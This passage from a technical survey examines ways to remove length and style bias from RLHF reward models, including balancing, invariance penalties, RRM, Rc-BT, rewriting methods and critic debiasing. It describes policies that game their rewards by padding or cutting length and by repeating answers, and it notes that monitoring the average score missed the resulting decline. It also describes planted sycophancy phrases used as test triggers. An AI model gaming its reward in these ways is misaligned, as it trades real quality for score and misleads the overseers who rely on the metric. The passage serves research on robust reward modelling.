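| CausalRM | Unspecified irrelevant features | Nothing | Yes |

The extra heads add little computation, and ALBM's increase the time for a forward pass by 0.75%. Retraining the reward model takes more, and a developer using ODIN or ALBM would have to repeat it for each newly discovered bias. A probe needs only one pass over the contrasting responses, and applying it takes negligible computation. SteerRM has to run an autoencoder at every layer it edits, and suitable autoencoders exist for only some language models. All seven methods require access to the reward model's internals, unlike a correction to the finished scores.

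When a reward model can no longer use length, retraining lets it learn to use other evidence of quality. A projection can't do this, because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The projection also removes anything else that lies along the same direction. Verbose solutions to maths problems contain more explanation as well as more words, so removing the direction found by the length probe may also remove some credit for explaining.

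Fein and colleagues measured such a loss directly in a test of stated confidence. They appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers, noted which version each reward model scored highest, and checked whether this choice reflected the model's ability to answer the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.18, and fully removing the confidence directions raised it to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the model's preference for confident answers had partly reflected which questions it could answer. Removing only half of each component left that model's correlation unchanged. Choosing how much to remove required knowing which answers were correct, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but not for most of what people ask an assistant.

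## Changing the preference data so that length or style no longer predicts the winner

The corrections described so far leave the preference pairs unchanged and try to counteract the bias a reward model learns from them. Developers can instead discard some pairs or add new ones so that length or style no longer predicts the winner, then train an ordinary reward model on the resulting data.

### Discarding pairs

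Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing, which discards pairs until the longer and the shorter response win equally often at each length difference. If the longer response wins 60 of the 100 pairs in a group with similar length differences, balancing discards 20 of those 60. In general, if the longer response wins a share $p$ above one half, balancing discards $2p-1$ of the group, so a group in which the longer response wins 80% of the time loses 60% of its pairs. In these groups, annotators chose the longer response in every discarded pair, sometimes for good reasons.

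Balancing also does more than remove a bias. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response with probability $\sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is its lead in their own judgement. Balancing keeps a pair won by the longer response only $(1-p)/p$ times as often as a pair won by the shorter one, so among the remaining pairs the longer response wins with probability

$$\sigma\left(\Delta r - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

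With $p = 0.6$, the subtracted term is 0.41. If annotators think two answers are equally good, the longer one wins only 40% of the balanced pairs. This happens even if annotators never cared about length and longer answers won because they contained more. A reward model that fits the balanced pairs well will therefore penalise length at a given level of content. It meets the standard of zero correlation, but fails the standard that adding length alone should change nothing. A model that can't recognise content well has little left to learn from, which may be why accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance.

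Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. If response pairs are divided into ten groups by length difference, and each of four kinds of formatting can appear more in the longer response, more in the shorter one or equally in both, there are $10 \times 3^4 = 810$ groups to balance.

### Keeping every pair and penalising the difference

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, keep all the pairs and add a penalty to the training loss. They sort responses into bins by length and penalise any difference between the distributions of rewards in different bins:

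$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. ODIN's correlation term would not penalise rewards that rise with length and then fall by as much, but this penalty would. The unconditional version mixes preferred and rejected responses in each bin, while the conditional version applies the penalty to each set separately.

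Wang and colleagues want counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response would have earned the same reward had its length been different. They consider this too hard to enforce directly, because nobody can say what a response of length 100 would have been at length 50. They instead require the reward to be statistically independent of length, which they describe as only a necessary condition for invariance. It is necessary only if, as their causal diagram assumes, the part of a response that length does not affect is unrelated to length. If better writers also write more, a reward that depended only on quality would still correlate with length, and the penalty used to enforce independence would distort it.

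They trained policies with PPO from Llama-3 8B. To test for sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and at the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

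For length, Wang and colleagues plotted policies trained with many settings. Policies trained with either version did better against the starting model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A stronger setting also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which they interpret as reduced bias. But a reward model that had begun to favour responses simply for being short would show the same trend.

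The penalty can also remove useful information. The researchers skewed a set of film reviews so that certain topics went with positive ratings. On these reviews, the conditional version reduced a measure of bias towards reviews mentioning comedy from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The unconditional version reduced the bias only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89.5%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias and raised accuracy.

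### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Balancing and the invariance penalty both require someone to name the feature. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding pairs that contain responses written for other prompts.

Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg, and annotators preferred answer $E^+$ to answer $E^-$. Shuffling the dataset twice supplies two more examples, perhaps a question about tides with answers $T^+$ and $T^-$ and a request for a limerick with answers $L^+$ and $L^-$. Liu and colleagues keep the egg prompt and pair the six responses in every possible way. One of the 15 pairs is the original, and simple rules supply labels for the other 14:

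| Pairs shown with the egg prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $E^+$ against each of the four borrowed responses | 4 | $E^+$ wins |
| $E^-$ against each of the four borrowed responses | 4 | $E^-$ wins |
| Two borrowed responses against each other | 6 | Tie |

Each answer about eggs also appears under two other prompts, and under each it loses to both of the responses written for that prompt. Over the whole dataset, each response therefore wins four of the added pairs and loses four. Length, formatting, tone and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt are therefore equally common among the winners and losers of those pairs.

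Liu and colleagues justify the method with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The preference label has two possible causes: a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and an artefact, which depends only on the responses. Ordinary pairs can't always show whether an arrow runs from the artefact to the label, because the artefact and the contextual signal may be perfectly correlated. Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs rule out this arrow, because it would contradict the labels on those pairs.

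This argument relies on the label rules being right. A limerick is a bad answer to a question about eggs, but a borrowed reply such as "Could you tell me more?" might be better than a poor answer written for the prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that even the rejected response is acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. They acknowledge that an unsafe rejected response would wrongly win four pairs, and that a tie between a safe and an unsafe response is also undesirable. They propose screening the added pairs with a safety model or AI feedback, but did not do so in these experiments. The ties also give no credit for clear writing when the response is off topic.

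There is also a gap in the guarantee. Consider the reward

$$r(x,y) = m(x,y)\,\big(K + b\,|y|\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the response is about the prompt's subject and 0 if not, and $K$ is a large positive number. This reward fits all 14 added pairs in the example. The egg answers beat the borrowed ones, and the borrowed ones tie at zero. Yet it still adds $b$ for every token of an on-topic answer, and only the original pairs determine $b$. In about 60% of those, the preferred response was longer. The graph doesn't rule this out, because a length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers depends on the prompt and so counts as part of the contextual signal. A policy in training nearly always stays on topic, so it would receive the full bonus.

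The added pairs may still help by making the bias harder to learn. The simplest length bonus applies to every response, and training on the ties penalises it. But this does not guarantee a less biased policy. In the simpler version that Singhal and colleagues tried, one policy wrote longer responses even though the correlation between reward and length had fallen.

### What RRM achieved

Liu and colleagues trained their models from Gemma-2-9B on about 700,000 preference pairs. These models read two responses together and predict which one wins, instead of scoring each separately. Most of the added pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team ran an ordinary model on a random half of them and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The combined dataset had 2.4 million pairs, and its preferred responses were slightly shorter on average than its rejected ones.

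Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers then used the models to choose the best of 64 responses and to select pairs for DPO. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with length in characters.

| Reward model and policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
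|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best-of-64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best-of-64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM raised both win rates, even though its answers were much shorter than those obtained with the ordinary reward model, whether the reward model was used to choose answers or to train the policy. This is better evidence than a gain in the length-controlled rate alone. ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, with 8.39 out of 10 against RRM's 8.31. The ties made almost no difference, even though they are the only added pairs that directly penalise a length bonus for off-topic responses. Much of the benefit may come simply from training the model to take the prompt into account.

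In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They added the same phrase to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled responses and ran best-of-N. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. Because the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, the test doesn't show whether a policy would learn to produce it.

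### Comparing two prompts for one response

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, also edit the prompt and leave the responses unchanged. They want a reward model to recognise when a user has asked for a certain length, and to treat that request separately from quality. In preliminary tests, reward models trained in the usual way on prompts with length instructions quickly learned to follow the instructions but became less sensitive to the quality of the content.

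Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT) compares two prompts for the same response:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big)$$

Each ordinary preference pair gives two new comparisons, each of which scores one response under two prompts. If the preferred response has 120 words, adding "Use at most 50 words" to the prompt makes the response a worse fit, so it should score higher with the original prompt. If the rejected response has 60 words, adding "Use at most 80 words" creates a request that the response satisfies, so it should score higher with the added instruction. A program can produce these comparisons by counting words, without another language model. The reward model trains on them together with the original pairs.

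Because the response is the same on both sides, its quality and style can't explain the label. What matters is whether its length fits the instruction. But anything else that depends only on the response cancels too, including a length bonus. If the reward is $q(x,y) + b\,|y|$, then

$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = q(x_1,y) - q(x_2,y)$$

and the new comparisons fit equally well for any value of $b$. They can teach a reward model to obey a request for brevity, but they don't directly stop it from favouring long answers when there is no such request. Any reduction in that preference has to come indirectly, perhaps because the network learns to represent length separately from quality.

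Cai and colleagues report such a reduction. Their reward model did better than an ordinary reward model and two other debiasing methods, ODIN and R-DA, across several base models and datasets. They also trained policies with a matching version of DPO. These policies had the highest win rates on quality and produced shorter responses than the baselines.

### Rewriting responses and relabelling them

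Neither borrowed responses nor added instructions show the reward model the same answer at two lengths. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use GPT-4o-mini to create such examples. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and asked GPT-4o-mini for two kinds of rewrite:

- Content-fixed rewrites change the length but are meant to keep the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases.
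- Length-fixed rewrites change the meaning, for example by replacing facts or removing details, but stay in the same one of five length bins.

A policy might pad its answers with something closer to filler and repetition than to the extra explanation a model tends to add when simply asked for a longer answer.

Kim and colleagues next look for pairs in which length seems to have decided the outcome. Suppose a reference reward model gives a score of 2.0 to response $A$, which has 300 tokens, and 1.5 to response $B$, which has 80. GPT-4o-mini then shortens $A$ to about the length of $B$, and the new version $A'$ scores 1.2, so the preference flips. They classify a pair as length-biased if this happens in more than half of its comparisons, and 47.4% of the pairs met this criterion.

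For each flip, they add a training pair with the new label, so $B$ beats $A'$. They also add pairs in which an original response beats its length-fixed rewrite. This produces about 412,000 training pairs.

The reference model, rather than a person, assigns the new label "$B$ beats $A'$" once the lengths match, and this label can reverse the choice of the annotators who originally preferred $A$. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between responses of similar length reflects content, but the rewriter may have removed something useful from $A$ or made it clumsy. The length bins are also wide. One runs from 204 to 377 tokens, so two responses counted as equal in length can differ by more than 80%.

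The length-fixed pairs also depend on the assumption that changing an answer's content makes it worse. In one published example, the original answer describes a musician's albums and the rewrite adds the titles of two hit songs. Many readers would consider this an improvement, but the labelling rule makes the rewrite the losing answer. Because a rewrite loses in every length-fixed pair, a reward model could fit these labels partly by learning to score GPT-4o-mini's style lower.

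Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites by training a classifier to decide whether two responses have the same meaning. They discarded the rewrites that failed, only about 1,000 of 474,000 content-fixed pairs and 5,000 of 471,000 length-fixed ones. But the classifier's training labels came from the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini, and its training examples were mostly the same rewrites it later checked. The low discard rate is therefore weak evidence that the rewriter changed only what it was supposed to.

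They used the new pairs to train three reward models, one starting from the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and two from an existing reward model built on it. For one of those two, they trained only a small set of added weights. That model favoured longer responses about as much as before, so they did not use it for PPO, and the table below leaves it out. They measured the accuracy in the table on Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred a much shorter response. They trained the policies with PPO, and the win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat.

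| Reward model | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| New pairs, from language model | 50.8% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
| New pairs, from existing reward model | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The existing reward model usually chose the longer response even when people preferred the shorter one. After full training on the new pairs, accuracy was about 50%, or chance. That is consistent with losing a preference for length, but not with learning to recognise which short answers are better. All five models also averaged between 48.6% and 50.6% accuracy on the first version of RewardBench.

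The policies still improved clearly, with a higher win rate even before adjusting for length. The benchmark results don't explain why such inaccurate reward models produced this gain. The comparison with ODIN is less informative, because Kim and colleagues trained its policy with different software and settings.

### Improving or damaging one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) rewrite answers to change their quality instead of their length. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to list what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then improves a weak answer, or worsens a good answer, on one of these attributes. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, with the better version as the winner.

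These pairs alone could strengthen a length bias, since a clearer or more complete answer is often longer. CROME therefore also shows pairs of answers alongside an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tie between two answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The ties therefore discourage any preference that doesn't depend on the question. Like RRM's ties, they don't rule out a length bonus that applies only to relevant answers.

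Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewrites. With a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for CROME. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM came from safety, where its accuracy was 87.1% against RRM's 74.7%, and from reasoning, where it was 94.4% against 87.3%. With a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, CROME was less accurate than RRM on difficult chat questions, at 65.8% against 69.2%.

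They also used reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME beat both baselines on 21 of them. But CROME's accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from being more accurate overall, not from being less sensitive to the changes.

One explanation is that Gemini's rewrites taught the reward model more about what makes an answer correct or safe. Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B to test whether the method depends on a strong rewriter. RewardBench accuracy fell to 85.2%, still above RRM's. Every version with ties also did better than one without, so both parts of the method seem to contribute.

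No policy was trained on the CROME reward. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to RRM's for 45.5% of prompts, preferred RRM's for 22.0%, and judged the rest ties. All the candidates came from an unchanged Gemma model, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would learn to do to get a higher reward.

### Where the word "causal" is earned

All five methods apart from balancing either have been presented in causal terms or try to separate quality from a correlated feature, but they intervene on different things.

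| Method | What changes | Basis for the new labels | Optimisation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Some pairs are left out | No new labels | PPO |
| Invariance penalty | Only the training loss | No new labels | PPO |
| RRM | The prompt shown with two responses | The response written for the prompt wins; others tie | Best-of-N, DPO |
| Rc-BT | A length instruction in the prompt | Whether the word count fits | DPO |
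| Content- and length-fixed rewrites | The response | A reference model's choice; content changes count as damage | PPO |
| CROME | The response; the prompt in ties | The requested improvement or damage; ties | Best-of-N |

Balancing and the invariance penalty use only associations in the collected data. RRM and Rc-BT make an exact intervention, because they change the prompt and leave the response identical. But they intervene only on the prompt, so under either method the reward can still favour longer answers to ordinary questions.

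Rewriting a response comes closer to showing how extra length affects the reward, but the intervention is only as good as the rewriter. Kim et al. and CROME compare rewrites with originals, rather than with other rewrites as RATE does, so the rewriter's unintended changes remain in the training pairs.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated. They also argue formally that pairs separating the two are possible in principle, because separate instructions can set each one. This doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini followed both instructions. And if longer answers are preferred mostly because they contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argue, holding information fixed removes much of what makes them attractive in real data.

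Srivastava and colleagues call their rewrites imperfect and warn that even a paraphrase may accidentally change quality, which is one reason they prefer ties made by placing both answers under an unrelated question. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on their pairs can recover the true causes of quality even when there are many spurious features. One condition is that changing a real quality never changes a spurious feature. Their own example of an answer whose length changes as it becomes clearer violates this condition.

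Better labels are possible where answers can be checked, as with the maths problems that Fein and colleagues used. For open-ended questions, people would have to judge the rewritten pairs, and none of the methods here that add training pairs relies on human labels for them.

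## Why a reward uncorrelated with length can still pay for changing it

Subtracting the fitted relation between length and reward makes the two uncorrelated on the responses used for the fit, but a policy may still be able to raise its reward by changing length. When better answers also tend to be longer, the subtraction removes some of the reward for quality along with the bias, so of two equally good answers, the shorter one scores higher. The fit also usually combines many prompts, while a policy gains only by improving on other answers to the same prompt, and among those answers length and reward may still be correlated. Finally, the fit is based on collected responses, which may differ from what the policy later writes.

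### An example with two variables

The following example is an invented calculation, not a result from any of the papers. Let $q$ be quality and $\ell$ length, both in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.6. A reward model scores responses to a prompt as

$$r = q + 0.5\,\ell$$

The direct effect of length is 0.5. A regression of score on length gives a steeper slope of 1.1, because each extra unit of length comes with 0.6 units of quality on average. Subtracting that slope leaves

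$$r' = q + 0.5\,\ell - 1.1\,\ell = q - 0.6\,\ell$$

This reward has no correlation with length, so it would pass any check based on correlation. But if two answers are equally good and one is a unit shorter, the shorter one scores 0.6 higher. The correction has replaced a bonus of 0.5 per unit of length with a penalty of 0.6.

To see how optimising each reward changes a policy, suppose the features of the reference policy's responses have the same correlation and follow a normal distribution. Lamparth and colleagues derive the optimal policy for this case when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each feature's average shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$, while the features' spread and correlations stay the same. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta^2$.

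Rewards with different spreads move the policy different distances from the reference at the same $\beta$. A fairer comparison chooses $\beta$ separately for each reward, so that every policy ends up at the same KL divergence from the reference. Here that divergence is 0.5, where optimising quality alone would raise quality by exactly one standard deviation.

| Reward | Weight on length | Quality gain, equal KL | Change in average length, equal KL | Quality gain, $\beta = 1$ |
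|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.5 | 0.96 | +0.81 | 1.30 |
| Direct effect removed | 0 | 1.00 | +0.60 | 1.00 |
| Full decorrelation | −0.6 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |

At equal KL, fully decorrelating the reward from length loses a fifth of the possible gain, while the original bias loses only 4%. The bias did little harm because it pushed the policy towards longer answers, which were usually better.

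A policy optimised only for quality would write answers 0.6 standard deviations longer, because the better answers are longer. Full decorrelation keeps average length unchanged by favouring answers that are unusually short for their quality, so it isn't neutral about length.

Length can also fall. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.6 in the collected data but only 0.2 in the reference policy's responses. At the same KL divergence, optimising the reward $q - 0.6\,\ell$ shortens responses by 0.38 standard deviations. Quality rises by 0.83, compared with 0.91 without the correction.

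The last column of the table shows the effect of correcting the reward without changing $\beta$. Full decorrelation reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.36 to 0.80, so the KL penalty is larger relative to the reward and the policy moves less. The KL divergence falls by about two thirds. Some of the quality loss therefore comes from weaker optimisation, and a lower $\beta$ would reverse that part.

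A correction can also increase the spread of the reward. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length is negatively correlated with the other features that raise the reward. Removing the length term increases the reward's variance from 1.25 to 2, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by about a fifth. Many PPO implementations rescale the rewards in each batch, which partly offsets such changes.

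### Why the data don't reveal the direct effect

Anyone who could measure $q$ would find the direct effect by regressing the score on both quality and length. Without $q$, the data consist only of scores and lengths, which can be exactly the same for very different reward models. Each row below describes a reward model whose scores have a variance of 1.85 and rise by 1.1 per unit of length. The quality gains are again at a KL divergence of 0.5.

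| Score | Correlation of quality and length | Correct amount to subtract | Quality gain, uncorrected | Quality gain after subtracting $1.1\,\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.36\,q$ | 0.81 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| $q + 0.5\,\ell$ | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| $0.8\,q + 1.1\,\ell$ | 0 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The same subtraction raises the quality gain from 0.59 to 1.00 if the reward model is biased in the way the correction assumes, and lowers it from 1.00 to 0.59 if the reward model scores only quality. Collecting more scored responses wouldn't distinguish these cases.

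Preference labels don't settle the matter either, because separating the effects of content and length requires some way to recognise the content.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that estimating the direct effect requires either intervening on length or making strong assumptions about which features are independent, and preference data can't justify those assumptions. For example, Liu and colleagues' method of borrowing responses from other prompts builds its assumptions into the labels.

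Length may also affect quality through several other features of an answer. A longer answer can be more comprehensive, but it can also contain more hedging or less flattery, and readers may care about each of these for its own sake. The size of the direct effect of length therefore depends on which other features we hold fixed.

### When a correction removes too much

Overcorrection means that a correction lowers the true reward, either because it subtracts too much or because the feature it removes carried information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues use the term only when the policy doesn't also shift on another spurious feature.

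They propose separating the two causes by applying the correction at several strengths between none and full, and measuring the policy's true reward each time. If some partial strength beats no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and rescaling it won't help.

In the two-variable example at equal KL, subtracting 45% of the fitted slope works best, and subtracting any smaller or larger share up to 74% does at least as well as no correction. A developer who tried subtracting only the full slope would see quality fall and might conclude that length bias wasn't worth correcting.

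Lamparth and colleagues describe the test with $\beta$ held fixed, which gives the wrong answer in this example. At $\beta = 1$, the quality gain falls steadily from 1.30 without correction to 0.64 at full strength, because the policy moves less as the spread of the scores shrinks. As a result, no partial correction appears to help. Their normalised version of the correction avoids this by rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread.

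Published results are mixed on how often overcorrection happens. In Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments, the length-controlled win rate was highest with the correction at full strength for every combination of policy and reward model they tried. This is evidence against overcorrection in those experiments, at least by that measure.

Length balancing, which produced weaker policies on WebGPT, looks worse. Lamparth and colleagues consider its results consistent with overcorrection, but they don't treat overcorrection as established because nobody measured other features of the policy or tried partial balancing. They draw a similar conclusion about the newer reward models that score a correct solution lower when it is verbose. The developers' data curation seems to have overcorrected these models for length, but a shift onto some unmeasured feature would also fit the results.

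### Many prompts in one fit

A slope fitted across prompts can be wrong even if quality is unrelated to length. In the earlier example of essays and factual answers, a line fitted to all six responses rose by 0.75 points per 100 words, although longer answers to the same question always scored lower.

Subtracting 4 from every essay's score has no effect on best-of-N or on a policy trained under the KL penalty, as explained earlier, but it lowers the fitted slope from +0.75 to −0.07. Two reward models that would train identical policies therefore receive very different corrections, and after correction they train different policies.

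The pooled slope is a weighted average of a slope within prompts and a slope between them:

$$g_{\text{pooled}} = s\,g_{\text{within}} + (1-s)\,g_{\text{between}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the variance in length that comes from differences among answers to the same prompt. Suppose $s$ is 0.4, the reward rises by 0.1 per 100 tokens within prompts, and the average reward for a prompt rises by 0.6 per 100 tokens of average answer length. The pooled slope is then 0.4. Subtracting it leaves a slope of −0.3 within prompts, so the corrected reward penalises longer answers three times as strongly as the original favoured them.

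Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centred version of the correction, which subtracts each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. This removes the differences between prompts, but it needs at least two responses per prompt, and usually more for a reliable slope. Centring doesn't solve the problem of unmeasured quality, because all the answers in the two-variable example could be responses to a single prompt.

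### A slope that changes with the data

When a regression leaves out quality, its fitted slope depends on how strongly quality and length are correlated in the collected responses. In the two-variable example, a correlation of 0.2 would give a slope of 0.7 instead of 1.1 for the same reward model. Responses from another language model, or to another kind of question, could therefore produce a different correction.

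Curvature creates a further dependence, even when the regression includes every relevant feature. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate this with a reward that contains a squared term. Calling their three features length $\ell$, confidence $c$ and quality $q$, the reward is

$$r = \ell + c + q + \ell^2$$

The true reward depends only on quality. In the reference policy's responses, length correlates at 0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality. The researchers fit a linear coefficient for length, subtract the length term, and calculate the optimal policy at $\beta = 4$. They then repeat the procedure with fitting data whose average length is 1.5 standard deviations lower, leaving the reward model and the reference policy unchanged.

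| Average length in the fitting data | Fitted coefficient | Length terms left in the reward | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | $\ell^2$ | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| −1.5 | −1.4 | $2.4\,\ell + \ell^2$ | +0.70 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The changes are relative to the policy trained on the uncorrected reward, and those in length follow from the paper's formulas.

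The coefficient changes sign because $\ell + \ell^2$ falls until $\ell = -0.5$ and rises after that. Most of the shorter responses lie on the falling part, where length appears to lower the reward. Subtracting a length term with a negative coefficient rewards length, so a correction meant to reduce length bias makes responses longer. Quality improves in this case, but only because the longer responses happen to be slightly better. In both cases the policy's confidence also changes, although the correction didn't target it.

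Lamparth and colleagues checked the calculation by fitting reward models to 100,000 simulated preferences, 50 times for each case. The changes in confidence and quality closely matched the predictions, but the example deliberately uses a strong curve and a large shift in the fitting data. In the linear version of their model, with every feature measured, the coefficient doesn't depend on the data.

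Real reward models are unlikely to be that simple. In Zhao and colleagues' dialogue data, for example, the reward curve flattened after about 100 tokens. A slope fitted to short replies would be much too steep for a policy that writes 300-token replies, and subtracting it would reward that policy for shortening them. A local fit such as Huang and colleagues' can follow the curve, but only across the lengths in its data.

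### Two corrections re-tested with best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues tested how much these problems matter for published corrections. They applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models and used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval and the GSM8K maths problems.

This correction, mentioned earlier, nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval but slightly raised the average within-prompt correlation, to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation ended up negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it had been positive before. On GSM8K, it ended up positive for all five models and larger than before for the four newer ones.

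The effects on the selected responses varied. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues count two of the declines as larger than their margin for noise. Those two declines could reflect overcorrection or a shift onto some other feature, since the test didn't measure other features. All of these cases would have looked like successes if judged by the pooled correlation alone.

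These results show that removing the pooled correlation is weak evidence about whether selection will improve. They don't show that the calibration is useless. The researchers left its settings untuned, and a lower strength might have avoided some of the losses. A correlation of about 0.1 also accounts for only 1% of the variation in reward, so the remaining dependence on length was weak, whether positive or negative.

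Fein and colleagues' probe did better, improving the outcome for four of the five reward models. One likely reason is that differences between prompts and in correctness mostly cancel in the responses used to build it. But the comparison isn't fully independent, because some of the same researchers developed the probe. They also built it from grade-school maths solutions like those in one of the two tests.

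Best-of-64 optimisation is also limited because it can only choose among responses the reference policy produces, whereas training can make the policy produce responses the reference would almost never generate.

### What a policy did as the debiasing grew stronger

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies against rewards with different amounts of length debiasing. The rewards came from a critic, a network trained to predict whether a maths solution will be correct. PPO normally uses a critic to estimate the expected reward, but the researchers froze one after training and used its predictions as the reward.

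The critic was biased towards short solutions. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, its scores correlated with length at −0.43. Incorrect solutions were also longer on average, so part of the overall relation between score and length was justified.

Li and colleagues could check the answers with a program, which gave them the measure of quality that preference data lack. They sorted solutions into ten groups by length and calculated how the critic's average score varied between groups, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. They averaged the two results and subtracted this average from the critic's score. This kept the difference in score between correct and incorrect solutions, which an ordinary regression on length would have partly removed.

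They then used the debiased score directly as the reward and varied how much of the length curve they subtracted. Debiasing strength is the typical size of the subtracted differences within a group of eight responses, as a share of the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

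| Debiasing strength | Training steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without debiasing, the policy made its responses much shorter. As debiasing grew stronger, the responses shrank less, and with enough debiasing they became much longer. A strength slightly above 16% might have kept length roughly constant, but the 16% run still lost about two thirds of its peak gain in accuracy.

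Even with the curve Li and colleagues used in their final method, the correlation between score and length was −0.26 among correct solutions and +0.22 among incorrect ones. One set of length offsets can't remove two opposite trends, which helps explain why no single curve solved the problem. A policy can therefore still raise its reward by shortening correct solutions or lengthening incorrect ones.

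The 56% run had both the highest peak and the lowest final score. By the end, 97% of its responses hit the 5,120-token limit. Few of them repeated text word for word, but the average response stated its answer about 68 times, up from fewer than two at the start. The critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so monitoring that average would not have revealed the decline.

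The exact figures are uncertain because the four runs lasted for different numbers of steps and each peak is a single evaluation on a small test. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with no KL penalty. A preference reward model with a KL penalty might allow less drift. Still, the pattern in length is very regular, and it comes from changing the correction while keeping the critic and the starting policy the same.

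### Replacing the score with a threshold

The remedy in *Unlocking the Critic* is to stop paying for small differences in score. The policy receives 1 if the debiased score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,v(x,y) - b(|y|) > \tau\,\big]$$

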